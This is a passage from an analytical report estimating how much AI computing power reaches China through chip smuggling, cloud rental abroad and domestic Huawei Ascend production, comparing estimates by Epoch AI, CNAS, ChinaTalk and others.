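If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Supermicro total, the database would shrink from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e, and the diversion estimate would fall by almost 30%. A complete overlap is unlikely, since the indictment mentions other customers. The charges are also a reason to raise the estimate, because they make it more likely that chips bought for Megaspeed went to China. Epoch AI had treated that claim as anywhere from entirely false to entirely true.

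The evidence against Megaspeed began with a gap between its reported imports and the equipment found at its sites. Press reports said that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, worth about $1.7 billion at the average price. Such a gap can show that chips are missing from known sites, but not where they went. Some could have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not visited.

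Governments in the region had not settled the question by November 2026. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister first said there was no credible evidence to justify an investigation of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Three days later, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking whether anyone had re-exported its chips. Singapore, which had investigated Megaspeed in 2025, said it had received little help from US authorities.

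Most of the other cases also rest on unproven allegations. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over transactions that prosecutors valued at $390 million. Two entries in Epoch AI's database, for $250 million and $140 million, add up to that amount and appear to describe this case. The evidence is firmer for a company called Hao Global, where a plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s, but that is less than 1% of the database.

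### Counting the sellers inside China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year, and does not depend on prosecutors. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips, and its reporter spoke to 11. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024, following CNAS. For 2025 it widened the range to between 20 and 200, because fewer reports had counted the sellers.

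Nobody has good data on how much each vendor sells. Some sellers handled dozens of chips a month, while one described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI therefore used a wide range from CNAS, 204 to 12,000 chips a year per vendor, and allowed for larger vendors during the months in 2025 when the United States blocked sales of the H20.

With a range this wide, a few large vendors can dominate the total. If sales follow a lognormal distribution, the typical vendor in this range sells about 1,560 chips a year, but the average is about 2,700 because a few sell far more. Multiplying by 75 vendors gives about 120,000 chips using the typical figure and about 200,000 using the average. The average is the correct figure to use, but it depends heavily on the biggest sellers, who may be the least willing to discuss their business with reporters.

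Vendors' sales may also rise and fall together, for instance when a crackdown reduces supply, so Epoch AI simulated them as partly correlated. Treating every vendor as independent would make the total look too certain, because high and low guesses would cancel out, while giving them all the same sales would make it look too uncertain.

Some buyers import chips themselves instead of using a vendor. To account for them, Epoch AI assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through the visible market (90% interval 57% to 96%) and scaled up the total. The resulting median was about 700,000 H100e for the whole period, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

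For a more direct estimate, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stated quantities implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips. Stock also differs from annual sales, because a vendor may restock many times a year or hold chips that nobody buys.

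### Why the combined range is narrower

In each run of its simulation, Epoch AI drew one total from the diversion estimate and another from the resale estimate, then took a weighted average. It gave the diversion estimate more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The resulting interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million is narrower than the interval for either estimate.

For example, suppose two estimates are each equally likely to be 300, 600 or 1,200, which gives nine equally likely pairs. The average is 300 only if both estimates are 300, so the chance of the lowest value falls from one in three to one in nine, as does the chance of the highest. The median of the nine averages is 750, above the original median of 600, because a high draw raises the average by more than a low draw reduces it. For the same reason, Epoch AI's combined median of 660,000 is closer to the higher of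 its two estimates, even though the lower one has more weight.

Averaging the two estimates narrows the range only if their errors are at least partly independent. If both estimates are lognormal and fully independent, weights of 60% for diversion and 40% for resale reproduce Epoch AI's published median and interval almost exactly. If the two estimates were always too high or too low together, the same weights would give a median of about 600,000 and an interval from 200,000 to 1.9 million.

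The two estimates share some evidence, including five of the smaller cases and some of the same newspaper investigations. But the greatest uncertainty in the diversion estimate comes from the detection rate, while in the resale estimate it comes from sales per vendor, and an error in one need not imply an error in the other. An interval that accounted for the shared evidence would probably be somewhat wider than the published one, though not as wide as if the estimates were fully dependent.

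Combining the estimates also reduces the influence of the detection rate. With 60–40 weights and the resale estimate fixed at 700,000, the combined total is about 1.1 million H100e at a detection rate of 10% and about 380,000 at 80%, so an eightfold difference in the detection rate changes the total less than threefold. At 80%, the diversion estimate would be less than a quarter of the resale estimate. Since both are supposed to measure the same thing, this gap is mild evidence against a very high detection rate.

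Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its own interval implies slightly less confidence, with about a 5% chance of a total below 290,000. The interval extends that low because most of the cases in the database are unproven. If many of the allegations are wrong, actual smuggling could be lower than the alleged volume, even after allowing for undiscovered cases.

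### Why the estimates differ more in H100e than in chips

CNAS published its estimate in June 2025, before either of the largest cases was well documented. It simulated small purchases through shell companies and larger ones through working cloud companies that pass on part of what they buy. Its median estimate was around 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, but its estimates ranged from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and ran a similar simulation for 2025.

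Epoch AI's cumulative estimate is about 23% higher than CNAS's in chips but 47% higher in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e because the average chip in Epoch AI's estimate is more powerful, as the ratio of the two measures in the last column below shows. Epoch AI converted the CNAS estimate to H100e.

| Estimate | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
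| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and that most of the rest were A100s, which are much slower. The CNAS model put the share of H100s and H200s at about 67%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half of smuggled chips belonged to the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. ChinaTalk's figures imply a Blackwell share of only about 30%, if the rest were as fast as H100s.

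Some evidence supports the higher share. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available model on the black market in mid-2025, and the Supermicro indictment describes diversions of B200s from April of that year. In November 2026, researchers reported traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). But a Chinese company could have rented those chips abroad, so the traces do not establish that anyone smuggled them.

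ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e is slightly inconsistent. It adds the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 to 312,000 H100e for 2025, which counts every chip in the CNAS estimate as equal to an H100. CNAS assumed a mix of chips that was slower on average, which would make the total about 415,000.

The choice of unit also changes how quickly smuggling appears to be growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China, measured in H100e, tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of chips rose by about two-thirds. The rest of the increase in computing power came from faster chips.

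The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's work, and all three used many of the same press reports. Their agreement to within a factor of two is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

### Checks from trade records and seizures

Trade records offer a more independent check, because two governments record the same shipment. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, a persistent gap between the two sets of records is evidence that one side is misreporting. In September 2026, Juniewicz applied this method to servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

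The direction of the gap fits smuggling. A seller in Malaysia breaking US export rules has a reason to hide the destination, while the buyer has less reason to hide the origin because selling the chips is legal in China. Teoh reports that Malaysia has also required permits to export AI chips of US origin since July 2025, which gives sellers another reason to misreport.

Ordinary differences in record-keeping could explain part of the gap. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, but these add far too little to turn $0.6 billion into $3.8 billion. Indirect shipments are a more plausible explanation. If a server travels from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company,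 notes that one broad customs category covers everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's most expensive AI servers, so how useful the records are depends on how finely officials divide that category.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e at the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, or about 130,000 at $25,000 per H100, a typical price in the smaller cases. Both figures are well below Epoch AI's median of 660,000, but they cover only shipments that Chinese customs recorded as servers from Malaysia. They can't be added to the known cases, because many of the same chips probably passed through Malaysia. The gap supports an estimate in the hundreds of thousands rather than the tens of thousands, but it doesn't show whether the total is closer to 400,000 or 900,000.

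Individual shipment records show far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a study by a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. The study also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

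These sums are far smaller than the other estimates. The 50 shipments amount to about 0.4% of the trade gap with Malaysia. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The study is good evidence that the routes exist and that some of the buyers are those the US rules are most intended to exclude, but it provides almost no information about the total volume smuggled.

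Seizures are just as small. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that they stopped another shipment in October. Both shipments had false customs declarations. Together they were worth about 1% of what Supermicro's former officials allegedly diverted. The detection rate can still be much higher than the seizure rate, because investigators can reconstruct a large scheme from company records long after the chips have gone.

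### From smuggled chips to usable computing power

Calculating an offset rate requires estimating how much computing power Chinese buyers gain, and counting smuggled chips may overstate it. Nvidia does not service smuggled equipment, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well buyers can run large clusters without that support. A failed chip matters little to someone who rents out single servers, but repeated failures can interrupt a training run that uses thousands of chips at once.

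Some chips may also be re-exported from China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. Their advertisements do not prove that they sold any chips, and nobody has published an estimate of the volume. Any such sales would still evade US controls, but they would not add to China's computing power.

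An analyst can allow for both problems by multiplying the estimate by a weight. If smuggled chips provide, say, 80% as much useful computing as lawfully bought ones, Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e becomes 528,000 H100e of leakage. Even a weight of 50% would only halve the estimate, whereas the two ends of Epoch AI's interval differ more than fivefold.

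## Estimating how much computing power is rented abroad

Chinese companies that rent chips abroad get working hardware with ordinary technical support. Until November 2026, most broke no US law by doing so. Rental also leaves more evidence than smuggling, such as contracts, company statements and large new buildings. But cloud companies keep their customer lists private, and published figures from spring 2026 range from 670,000 H100e to an upper limit of about 9 million.

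### Why most rental was lawful

Until November 2026, US export rules depended on where a chip was and who had bought it, and generally did not cover customers who used it over the internet. A Malaysian cloud company could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a company in Shanghai. The Decoder quotes an Nvidia spokesman as saying the rules allowed such clouds "by design".

Chinese companies could even rent chips inside the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that selling a chip to an American company in the United States is not an export, so BIS had little say over who later used it. BIS had more power over foreign data centres because it could attach conditions to chip exports, but it had not used that power to restrict rental. Tan thinks Chinese companies mostly chose foreign clouds anyway, probably because US agencies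 can collect intelligence more easily within US borders.

Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese magazine article from August 2026 on the growing risks of using South-East Asian computing power, lists three exceptions. A company on a US sanctions or export control list could not rent restricted chips without permission, nobody could use a shell company to deceive the cloud provider, and nobody could move the chips into China.

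Who owned the chips also mattered, because since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to supply a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere. Aolani Cloud, which rents chips to TikTok's owner ByteDance in Malaysia, told reporters that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them. Financing can make the difference between renting and owning less clear. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that, according to filings reviewed by Reuters, an Alibaba subsidiary had financed a Malaysian company linked to the cloud provider Megaspeed.

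US officials sometimes treated lawful rental as a problem. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the Chinese company Moonshot had trained a model on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, and called this a way around US controls. If Moonshot simply rented the chips from a lawful foreign owner, none of Caijing's exceptions would apply. BIS restricted large rentals in November 2026, while the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend BIS's authority to cloud services, was still pending in the Senate.

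### From reported contracts to a range

An analyst can get a lower bound by adding up the contracts that journalists and companies have disclosed, since some contracts never become public. For an upper bound, the analyst counts every chip that cloud companies could rent to anyone. A simulation then produces estimates between these bounds by giving each known project a range of possible sizes and adding an allowance for unreported projects.

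*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) uses reported deals to set a lower bound of 670,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Its upper bound starts with all the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold from 2022 through 2025.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million |
| After removing sales to China and to companies that provide no cloud services | 16 million |
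| After removing capacity that US frontier laboratories use | 11 million |
| After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers | 9 million |

The deduction for frontier laboratories is about 5 million H100e and includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. Deducting 4 million instead would raise the upper bound to about 10 million. A tighter bound would also require subtracting the chips that cloud companies use for their own products.

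Neither change would make the upper bound a realistic estimate, because most cloud customers are not Chinese. If Chinese companies rented 670,000 H100e, that would be about 7% of King's 9 million. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound, if the press reports are accurate.

ChinaTalk's simulation gave a higher figure, with a median of 1,026,000 H100e and a 90% range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk gave each known cluster a range, narrow for projects with a confirmed chip count and wide for the rest. The largest source of variation was a cluster that the US company Oracle provides for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The model also includes data centres in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals.

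| Estimate | H100e | Published | Evidence covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | 670,000 | 22 May 2026 | Deals reported by May 2026 |
| ChinaTalk, median | 1,026,000 | Spring 2026 | Projects reported by that spring, with no single cut-off date |
| King, upper bound | About 9 million | 22 May 2026 | Chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 |

ChinaTalk's range for computing power rented abroad is probably too narrow. ChinaTalk calls remote access the most uncertain part of its analysis, yet the upper end of this range is only three times the lower end, compared with seven times for its estimate of smuggled chips. It asked the four major US cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none gave an answer. A simulation cannot correct for that missing information, because the analyst has to choose the range for each known project and for undiscovered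 ones.

A separate ChinaTalk analysis worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and run Chinese models. It reached almost the same total for all routes combined, about 2.8 million H100e. This agreement only loosely supports the rental figure, because an error in the smuggling or domestic production estimates could cancel out an error in the rental estimate.

How important rental appears also depends on the estimate of China's existing computing power. ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic chips add up to about 1.8 million H100e, so renting another 1,026,000 would raise the total by 57%. King says renting the same estimated amount would increase China's computing power by at least 80%, which implies a starting total of no more than about 1.3 million.

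### Converting contracts into H100e

ByteDance's largest reported plan in Malaysia involves about 500 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each, or 36,000 B200s. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the cluster would provide 90,000 H100e. That is nearly twice the roughly 50,000 H100s that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years.

Aolani would own the chips and rent them to ByteDance. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, the hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, while Aolani was operating only about $100 million of equipment. It was not completely clear who would pay for the expansion. The Wall Street Journal reported the plan, citing unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*).

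The same conversion works for other deals.

| Customer and location | Chips | Approximate H100e | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | Planned |
| ByteDance, Indonesia | 7,000 B200s | 17,500 | Under consideration |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Agreed in December 2025 |
| Tencent, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 | Planned |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 5,750 | In use |

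Tencent's Japanese contract is worth $1.2 billion, according to Tan. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, describes the Indonesian contract, which is with Nscale, a British cloud company that also supplies ByteDance. The table treats each GB300 as one processor about as fast as a B200. Nvidia also uses that name for a module containing two processors, and if the reported number refers to modules, the deal would come to about 30,000 H100e.

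The five deals total about 166,000 H100e, a quarter of King's lower bound. Oracle's capacity for ByteDance probably accounts for much of the difference. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, credited that relationship with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. When a deal that important has no published chip count, it can easily change an estimate by more than all the well-documented contracts combined.

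Tan describes an argument that individual renters are too small to matter much, because INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. A rough calculation supports this for INF Tech. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. INF Tech's cluster would need about 11 months to perform that many, assuming it runs 8-bit arithmetic at 30% of its rated speed, while ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would need about 22 days.

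### Planned, installed and used capacity

The press often reports deals long before the chips start running. King writes that China "is renting, or will be renting" a sizable amount of computing power in Malaysia, so the lower bound may include capacity that nobody could use in May 2026. If the lower bound included ByteDance's whole planned cluster, the cluster would make up 13% of the total.

Announced capacity can also be much larger than what companies install. Caijing cites research showing that customers had contracted for more than 2.3 gigawatts of data centre capacity in Johor, up from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023. At 2.3 gigawatts, these data centres would hold about 2.8 million H100e if they all used the same mix of chips as one large campus there. But the contracts include unfinished buildings and ordinary data centre work that needs no AI chips. Yicai Global's *SE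 Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told partners in South-East Asia in late 2026 that it was temporarily suspending shipments, so some planned AI capacity may never open.

Satellite images give better evidence of installed capacity. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) uses them, along with cooling equipment and company statements, to estimate that the Johor campus had 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024, 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October. Its capacity has therefore doubled since King and ChinaTalk published their estimates. If Chinese companies rent half of the chips added since January, their access has grown by about 150,000 H100e at this site. But the images do not show who rents the chips, and even the chips' owner is unknown.

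Nvidia's sales records are less helpful, because the company records revenue by billing location. According to Caijing, customers in Singapore account for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but more than 99% of the equipment billed there ends up elsewhere.

Used capacity is smaller than installed capacity. Suppose a company plans to rent 90,000 H100e, the operator has installed 60,000, and the company's jobs occupy them 70% of the time. Average use is then 42,000 H100e, less than half of what the company planned to rent. But owned chips also sit idle, so an analyst who adjusts rented chips for idle time must do the same for chips inside China. The fairest basis for an offset rate is usually the number of installed chips that buyers could use, whether they own or rent them.

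### Serving foreign customers or training models for China

ByteDance has hundreds of millions of users outside China, so it would need servers abroad under any export policy. Reuters reports that ByteDance plans to use the Malaysian cluster for research outside China and to meet demand from customers worldwide. The chips it would have rented there without the cap belong in the baseline. If they made up 40% of the planned 90,000 H100e, the other 54,000 would count towards the offset rate.

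Training is different because a company can run a model anywhere once it has the weights. People in the data centre industry told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies train abroad and run their models for users at home, where it is harder to find capacity for demanding training jobs. TechSpot's *Alibaba, ByteDance moving AI training offshore* describes the same practice.

ChinaTalk, however, argued that the delay in sending data between China and foreign data centres probably made rented chips unsuitable for large-scale training. A reader's reply under the article, that distance was not much of a barrier, is more convincing, because chips in training exchange huge amounts of data with their neighbours in the same data centre but do not need to exchange it with China. Later events also count against ChinaTalk's view. After the November 2026 restrictions, Z.AI fell behind schedule on its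 next leading model, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Losing access to foreign chips would not have delayed the model if the company could have trained it just as easily at home.

An analyst can't tell from reported contracts or satellite images how a company divides its chips between training and serving customers, and the company can change the division from month to month. The analyst can, however, calculate the offset rate under several assumptions. If 30% of the computing power in ChinaTalk's median estimate went to foreign customers whom Chinese companies would have served from abroad anyway, rental would contribute about 718,000 H100e to the offset. At 60%, it would contribute about 410,000.

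### Renting compared with owning

For a buyer who cannot import chips lawfully, renting is often cheaper than buying smuggled ones. *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs*, an older Tom's Hardware report, gives a US price of $1.33 an hour for an H100 on a long contract. At that rate, a typical lawful price of $25,000 for the chip would pay for about two years of continuous rental. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, enough to pay for roughly three to four years of rental. The renter also avoids separate bills for electricity, repairs and the rest of the server.

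The advantage is less certain for recent contracts. Tencent's Japanese deal works out at $80,000 per B200, compared with about $69,000 per chip for the hardware in ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster. Tencent's payment presumably also covers power and staff. Its value depends on how many years of use it buys, and ownership would look much cheaper if the contract is short.

Moving data abroad takes time, but rarely enough to rule out renting. Caijing reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would take about 37 minutes to download over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and 120 terabytes of training text would take a little over a day to upload. Ten petabytes of video would take about three months, so a company with that much data would need faster links or have to ship it on disks. The reader who disagreed with ChinaTalk considered Chinese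 restrictions on sending user data abroad a larger obstacle than distance.

Renters also give up control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, the operator may share capacity among several customers and decide when new chips become available. The worst risk is losing access altogether. AsiaOne reported in December 2026 that Moonshot had warned that without foreign computing power, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months. Smuggled chips come without a warranty or official support, but a foreign government can't cut off access to them by ordering a cloud provider to do so.

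For the US government, rental has an advantage over smuggling because someone outside China still controls the hardware. Cloud companies say they generally do not monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they are technically able to. US surveillance law also lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Officials may therefore learn something about Chinese AI development that they could not learn from chips inside China.

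In practice, the US government may learn little from these rentals. As far as King knows, cloud companies do not tell it how much computing power Chinese customers rent. A customer can also rent through a shell company, disguise its location or divide a job among several data centres. The argument that rentals provide intelligence is strongest for American providers and weakest for small foreign ones, about which ChinaTalk found the least information.

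Tan also presents the case for waiting to cut off rental. The government could do so quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but only once, and doing it early would encourage China to replace American technology. The counterargument to waiting is that a cutoff stops a renter's future training but does not affect models the renter has already trained and downloaded.

### Counting the same chip twice

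Several companies can be involved in one rental. One may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent the chips and resell access to a start-up. An analyst who adds the building's capacity to the rental contract counts the same hardware twice. This could happen with DayOne Nusajaya, where the owner of the chips is unknown and the chips could already be part of a reported deal with a Chinese company.

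Overlap between rental and smuggling is harder to detect. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but it includes some of the roughly 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's known sites. Megaspeed also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). If the missing chips are in an undisclosed Malaysian data centre and Chinese customers use them there, they are rented rather than smuggled.

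The missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100e. Suppose one analyst assumes a 50% chance that they reached China and adds 55,500 H100e to the smuggling total. Another estimates rented computing power from Megaspeed's import records and counts all 111,000. Adding the two estimates gives 166,500 H100e, 50% more than the missing chips could provide.

To avoid this, an analyst should assign each group of chips probabilities that add up to one. If there is a 50% chance that the missing chips are in China, a 30% chance that Chinese customers rent them abroad and a 20% chance that they are in storage or serve someone else, the analyst would add 55,500 H100e to the smuggling estimate and 33,300 to the rental estimate.

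The error can grow when analysts adjust for undiscovered cases. In the worked version of Epoch AI's diversion estimate, the adjustments for inaccurate reports and undetected smuggling raise Megaspeed's 55,000 H100e to about 176,000. If Megaspeed's chips never left South-East Asia, the smuggling estimate would be too high by about 176,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's multiplier for undiscovered rentals could then count some of the same computing power again, even if the rental model didn't list Megaspeed by name.

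## Estimating what domestic chips replace

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures processors for Huawei's Ascend chips. Because the parts come from a few known factories, analysts can use their supply to estimate how many Ascends are made. Estimating how much of that output offsets US controls is harder, because many Ascends contain foreign parts and China would have made some of the chips without the controls.

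### From parts to finished chips

An AI chip is a package that combines processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of HBM. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, uses two dies and eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each. The scarcer part limits how many packages Huawei can assemble, and some packages fail during assembly:

Working 910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

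Seven million stacks, for example, would fill 875,000 packages if Huawei had at least 1.75 million good dies. At a packaging yield of 70%, about 610,000 of those packages would work. This estimate is approximate because the stack count is rounded. A supply of 6.75 million stacks would also round to 7 million, but would give about 590,000 working packages. The yield is uncertain too. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that industry sources told CSIS that 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, while Epoch AI assumes 80%.

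Tsai and Li, citing the Financial Times, put the Ascend 910C's yield, the share of dies on each silicon wafer that work, at nearly 40% in early 2025. SMIC is also slow. According to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware, it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Wafers that SMIC starts in June therefore count toward the following year's output.

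Memory has nevertheless become the tighter limit. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that China could make enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 but enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000. They expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 chips, so the forecast apparently ignores packaging losses. At a 70% packaging yield, the same memory would give 175,000 working chips.

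Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is much higher, at 1.5 million Ascends, because it includes chips that use foreign HBM or a slower kind of memory. The 950PR and 950DT in the table are two versions of Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 331,000 |
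| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 871,000 |

The H100e column shows the number of units multiplied by each chip's rated speed, and Epoch AI's own total is 880,000. Its 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look close to the SemiAnalysis forecast, but Epoch AI assumes a version of the 950DT that needs only four stacks, so it expects Huawei to use about half as many Chinese stacks.

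### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Huawei could not legally order Ascend dies from TSMC, so it obtained them through intermediaries. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that TSMC officially made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese company, but reverse engineering showed that they matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and maintains that it complied with the rules. A later teardown of a 910C found TSMC dies alongside HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that this was the same die investigators had examined in October 2024, and that production had since stopped (Notebookcheck).

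By Patel and colleagues' count, Huawei received more than 2.9 million of these dies. SemiAnalysis says they were enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. That calculation also leaves out packaging losses, but even at a 75% packaging yield, the dies could have supplied every Ascend in ChinaTalk's count of China's chips.

The foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came mainly from Samsung. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between when the US announced its controls on HBM in December 2024 and when it enforced them. Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. Epoch AI worked out how much of it was left at the start of 2026.

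| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks that China acquired | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's assumed share, 80% | 10.4 million |
| In 300,000 working 910Bs and 610,000 working 910Cs | −6.1 million |
| Lost in packaging, at an 80% yield | −1.5 million |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining stacks would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 left part of the stockpile unused.

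Both the TSMC dies and the foreign memory count as leakage, not domestic substitution. The dies reached Huawei despite a cap. Much of the memory crossed the border before the HBM controls took effect, so those purchases may not have broken them, but it is still a foreign input that the cap now covers. An analyst who treats stockpiled parts as domestic capacity will also overestimate future supply, because a stockpile can be used only once, while a factory produces more each year. A chip with both TSMC dies and Samsung memory should count as leakage only once.

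ChinaTalk's estimate of 904,000 H100e of domestic chips includes about 701,000 from Huawei. If all the Huawei chips depended on foreign dies or memory, reclassifying them as leakage would leave only about 203,000 H100e of domestic substitution, and some of the other Chinese designers may have used foreign parts too. The total offset would stay the same, but leakage would account for more of it. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes about 500,000 H100e of chips that probably use Chinese memory and 371,000 H100e that use foreign HBM.

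Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the domestic share could be lower still. CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, by the end of the year, but only 20% to 30% of its output worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix (Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relaying Reuters). In late November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Huawei was shipping memory under its own name without saying who made it. If the 240,000 950DTs with supposedly Chinese HBM used foreign memory, foreign parts would account for 57% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 instead of 43%.

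Smugglers still bring some foreign HBM into China. US rules ban exports of HBM by itself, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report that packaging firms elsewhere in Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to nearly useless processors and ship the packages to Hong Kong. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where technicians melt the solder to remove the memory, breaking many stacks. Huawei reportedly told some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship chip.

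The same report quotes a Shenzhen broker who said the price of one HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is one stack, the four in a 950DT would cost $16,000, close to the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the whole chip. This is one broker's account, but such a high price would be hard to explain if Chinese factories were meeting demand.

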